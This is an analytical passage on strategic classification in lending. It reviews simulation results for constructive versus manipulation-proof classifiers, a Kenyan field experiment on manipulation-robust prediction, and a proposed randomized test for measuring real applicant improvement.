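Chen and colleagues tested the constructive adaptation risk on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. Credit has 20,000 records and concerns credit card repayment, Adult has 48,842 and concerns income, German has 1,000 and concerns loan risk, and Spambase has 4,601 emails, some of them spam. On each dataset they trained four linear classifiers:

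- Ordinary: a logistic regression that ignores adaptation.
- Drop: a logistic regression without the manipulable features.
- Manipulation-proof: a classifier that anticipates people's full response and treats all of it as gaming.
- Constructive: a classifier that minimises the smooth version of the constructive adaptation risk.

The experiment used the same costs as the earlier lending examples, 1 per unit for an improvable feature and about 0.45 for a manipulable one, with no interactions. It also used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set.

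The table gives the averages in per cent. Deployment error is the error against the old labels if everyone only manipulates. The improvement rate is the share of unqualified people the rule accepts if everyone only improves.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Drop | Manipulation-proof | Constructive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | Error before adaptation | 29.52 | 29.66 | 29.86 | 29.60 |
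| | Deployment error | 34.69 | 29.66 | 36.85 | 29.41 |
| | Improvement rate | 43.70 | 40.82 | 34.62 | 55.50 |
| Adult | Error before adaptation | 23.05 | 33.55 | 24.94 | 27.22 |
| | Deployment error | 49.15 | 33.55 | 28.62 | 28.98 |
| | Improvement rate | 26.04 | 61.68 | 31.93 | 52.07 |
| German | Error before adaptation | 30.85 | 36.10 | 33.25 | 34.70 |
| | Deployment error | 39.30 | 36.10 | 37.10 | 34.15 |
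| | Improvement rate | 31.70 | 34.00 | 29.10 | 53.00 |
| Spambase | Error before adaptation | 7.11 | 10.18 | 11.52 | 14.37 |
| | Deployment error | 38.88 | 10.18 | 16.07 | 14.70 |
| | Improvement rate | 27.50 | 16.88 | 18.22 | 39.84 |

On Credit, the constructive classifier had a deployment error of 29.41% and an improvement rate of 55.50%, compared with 36.85% and 34.62% for the manipulation-proof classifier. The comparison is biased towards the constructive classifier because its training objective contains the two quantities the test measures. The manipulation-proof classifier trains against the full response, in which people change both kinds of feature and can close larger gaps, so it may set a threshold that is too high for qualified people who only manipulate. That would explain why it did worse on Credit than a classifier that ignores adaptation.

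Real applicants would probably mix the two kinds of change. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the manipulation-proof classifier rejects an applicant in the German data. Under the constructive classifier, her predicted route to acceptance includes clearing a missed payment and asking for a slightly smaller and shorter loan. The paper classes the changes to the loan request as manipulation. Neither deployment error nor the improvement rate describes what happens when people combine the two.

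### Where simpler methods did better

On Spambase, the classifier that dropped the manipulable features had lower error than the constructive classifier, both before adaptation and at deployment (10.18% compared with 14.70%). The constructive classifier had a higher improvement rate, but that is a doubtful advantage in a spam filter.

Dropping the manipulable features also did nearly as well on Credit, where its deployment error was 0.25 percentage points higher than the constructive classifier's. The standard deviation across the five folds was about 0.4 points for both methods, so this difference could easily be noise. On German the gap was about 2 points, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.6. The constructive classifier had a clearly lower deployment error than dropping features only on Adult. Even there, the manipulation-proof classifier had about the same error, and dropping features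 gave a higher average improvement rate, although that rate had a standard deviation of 19 points.

Chen and colleagues used the synthetic dataset to test what happens when the designer mislabels features. The dataset has two features that they treat as improvable, X₁ and X₂, and two that correlate with the outcome without affecting it, M₁ and M₂. In one test they labelled M₁ as improvable, and in another they labelled X₁ as manipulable.

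| Sorting | Classifier | Error before adaptation (%) | Deployment error (%) | Improvement rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Ordinary | 10.29 | 35.79 | 11.54 |
| | Drop | 28.00 | 35.15 | 13.13 |
| | Manipulation-proof | 11.91 | 24.10 | 14.63 |
| | Constructive | 10.19 | 20.61 | 23.49 |
| M₁ labelled improvable | Ordinary | 11.39 | 37.37 | 37.23 |
| | Drop | 10.52 | 10.53 | 39.74 |
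| | Manipulation-proof | 11.26 | 19.79 | 0.62 |
| | Constructive | 11.04 | 25.30 | 23.04 |
| X₁ labelled manipulable | Ordinary | 10.58 | 12.37 | 1.12 |
| | Drop | 35.77 | 41.51 | 5.74 |
| | Manipulation-proof | 29.52 | 27.68 | 3.36 |
| | Constructive | 10.80 | 23.58 | 19.82 |

When the features were sorted correctly, the constructive classifier was best on all three measures. When M₁ was wrongly labelled, the classifier that dropped the remaining manipulable feature had less than half the constructive classifier's deployment error and a much higher improvement rate. Part of this apparent success arose because the classifier kept M₁ and the test counted changes to M₁ as improvement when they were gaming. When X₁ was wrongly labelled, the ordinary classifier had the lowest deployment error, at 12.37% against 23.58%.

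The constructive classifier's results changed less than those of the other methods, with an improvement rate between 20% and 23% in all three tests. But this stability is little reassurance, because the improvement rate depends on how the features are sorted. A lender that sorted its features wrongly would calculate the same misleading figures and have no sign of the error.

### What the improvement rate counts

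Under the paper's formula, an unqualified person counts towards the improvement rate if the rule accepts her after she makes the best change to her improvable features. The formula does not require that change to make her qualified. A lower threshold can therefore raise the rate, just as the training objective rewarded it.

In the earlier example of five applicants, three of whom were unqualified, adding 0.7 to every score raises the improvement rate from two thirds to 100%. If the lender adds 2.5, it accepts all three without any saving, and the rate is still 100%.

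The paper's verbal definition of the improvement rate covers people whom the rule would originally reject but would accept after they improve. A rule that accepts everyone rejects nobody, so it would score zero under this definition, but it scores 100% under the formula.

The German dataset contains 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones, so a rule that accepted everyone would be wrong about 30% of people, before or after manipulation. All four trained classifiers had higher error than that on both measures. By the formula, accepting everyone would also achieve a perfect improvement rate, although it would give no one a reason to improve. Before comparing trained rules, a designer should calculate the same measures for accepting everyone and for rejecting everyone.

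The text of Chen and colleagues' preprint also disagrees with its tables in several places:

| Subject | Text | Table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constructive classifier, synthetic data | Deployment error of 20.11%, improvement rate of 23.04% | 20.61% and 23.49% |
| Manipulation-proof classifier, Credit | Improvement rate of 25.26% | 34.62% |
| Ordinary classifier | Highest deployment error on every dataset | Second highest on Credit |
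| Constructive classifier | Highest improvement rate on all four real datasets | Second highest on Adult |

None of these discrepancies reverses the main comparison on Credit, where the text's lower figure for the baseline would make the constructive classifier look even better. A result on the synthetic data is harder to explain. Manipulation cannot affect a rule that ignores all manipulable features, so its error should not change. This holds on all four real datasets, but on the synthetic one the error rises from 28.00% to 35.15%, even with the correct sorting. Chen and colleagues note that they could observe changes in true outcomes there, so they may have calculated deployment error differently, but they do not say so. They also do not report the change in true outcomes separately, which would have been the most direct test of their method.

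### The field experiment in Kenya

Simulations like these assume that people respond as the formula predicts. Björkegren and colleagues could compare predicted responses with real ones. In some weeks their app paid participants a fixed amount, which showed how people behaved without an incentive to adapt. In the last stage, the payment depended on a model's estimate of a characteristic such as income.

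The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic, the type of rule, and whether participants saw the formula. One type of rule was a standard linear model fitted with LASSO, a method that keeps only the most useful features. The other, which they call strategy-robust, also allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour. Participants who saw the formula also got a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

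According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), participants agreed to take part each week before they saw which rule applied to them, so the rule could not influence who signed up. The rule could still have influenced who uploaded their data at the end of the week, and the analysis leaves out anyone who did not upload.

The table gives the error averaged over all the characteristics. It is the root mean squared gap, in dollars, between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual characteristics.

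| Rule | Weeks without incentives | Incentives, formula hidden | Incentives, formula shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

The strategy-robust rule performed slightly worse than the standard rule when people had no reason to adapt, and 11% better when they knew the formula. For income alone the advantage was 5%, which could have been chance. In both the 2020 and 2025 versions of the paper, showing the formula reduces performance by 23% under the standard rule. If the designer also switches to the strategy-robust rule, the loss is about 8% in the 2020 version and 9.3% in the 2025 version.

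The researchers' model of behaviour predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule when the formula was shown, far above the actual $4.64. For the strategy-robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. The model ranked the two rules correctly but greatly overestimated the difference between them. A lender that relies on simulated applicants should expect similar errors.

The experiment did not measure true improvement. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they had no repayments to observe. They judged each rule against characteristics they treated as fixed, so their measure is a form of strategic error. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues say their model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome, such as studying for a test. If making more calls had helped someone earn more, the experiment would not have counted that as an improvement.

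Björkegren and colleagues cite other field studies that also concern gaming. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that determined eligibility for social programmes, and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. These studies show that people respond to real rules, but they do not estimate how often a rule makes people better qualified.

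### Designing a test in deployment

A lender could measure improvement directly by combining the random assignment used in Kenya with real loans:

1. Choose the participants before announcing any new rule, and assign them at random to a comparison group or to one of the new rules. Follow everyone, including people who never apply. Otherwise a rule that attracts existing savers could look as if it had created new ones.
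2. Record everyone's features and announce the rules. The comparison group keeps the old rule.
3. Allow enough time for real improvement. People can polish a profile in an afternoon but may need months to save $2,000, so a short test will find mostly gaming.
4. Record the features again and make the decisions. Lend to everyone the rules accept and to a random sample of those they reject.
5. Follow repayment, and check the features again a year later. A balance that disappears soon after the decision was probably borrowed.

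If applicants in different groups are likely to talk to each other, the lender can assign whole branches instead of individuals. It can also move branches to the new rule in a random order and, each month, compare those that have switched with those that have not. A recession would then affect both sides of the comparison. But the lender would need more applicants, because customers of the same branch tend to resemble each other.

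Björkegren and colleagues could give the same person a different rule each week because phone habits can change back quickly. Savings last longer, so an applicant who saved $2,000 under one rule would still have the money when the next rule started. The lender should therefore test each rule on new people.

Detecting gaming is not enough to show whether people improved. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) presents a method for identifying agents who game a model, but it assumes that any difference between their true and presented attributes is gaming. If the lender treated people's savings before the announcement as their true attributes, this method would count a year of real saving as gaming.

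### Lending to some rejected applicants

Step 4 is expensive, but without it the lender sees only whether the people it accepts repay. Researchers call this one-sided feedback or "apple tasting", and *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) cites work that studies it in strategic classification.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and the lender lends to one in ten of those it would otherwise reject, so each of these borrowers represents ten people. For simplicity, suppose also that both new rules would accept the same 400 people in the comparison group as the old rule does.

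| | Comparison group | Profile-heavy rule | Savings-heavy rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 400 | 600 | 550 |
| Accepted and repaid | 320 | 390 | 440 |
| Rejected but given a loan | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Rejected, given a loan and repaid | 18 | 11 | 12 |
| Estimated number able to repay | 500 | 500 | 560 |

The last row adds ten times the row above it to the number who were accepted and repaid. For the savings-heavy rule, the total is 440 + 120 = 560.

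Under the savings-heavy rule, 80% of accepted applicants repaid, the same share as in the comparison group. A lender that looked only at accepted applicants would conclude that the rule had changed nothing, even though it had made 60 more people able to repay. If the lender had no information about rejected applicants, it would know only that between 320 and 920 people could repay in the comparison group, and between 440 and 890 under the savings-heavy rule.

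The lender can calculate all five measures from the same data. To calculate the error against old labels, it has to assume that people who were still rejected did not change. Under that assumption, 120 of the 500 people who could have repaid without adapting are rejected under the savings-heavy rule, so the other 380 are accepted.

| Measure | Profile-heavy rule | Savings-heavy rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
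| Error before adaptation | 26% | 26% |
| Error after adaptation, against old labels | 32% | 29% |
| Error after adaptation, against new labels | 32% | 23% |
| Extra people accepted | 200 | 150 |
| Extra people able to repay | 0 | 60 |

The profile-heavy rule led to 200 more acceptances, but the number of people able to repay did not rise, which is the pattern gaming produces. The savings-heavy rule led to only 150 more acceptances but produced real improvement. If nobody lost the ability to repay, 60 of those 150 people became able to repay, 60 already could, and 30 still cannot.

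With groups of this size, however, the lender could not be confident in the result. The estimated rise of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 5, mostly because so few rejected applicants received loans. For an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need about 5,300 people in each of the two groups and would make about 550 loans to rejected applicants. If it lent to every rejected applicant, it would need only about 1,100 people per group, but it would make about twice as many of these risky loans. It could also lend to a larger share of the rejected applicants just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest, as long as it weighted each borrower by one divided by her chance of selection.

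The extra loans should have the same size and interest rate as the others, since a loan's terms can affect whether someone repays. The extra loans may weaken the incentive the lender is testing. If applicants know that one in ten rejected people gets a loan anyway, acceptance is worth 10% less to them, and the largest gap they will close shrinks by 10%.
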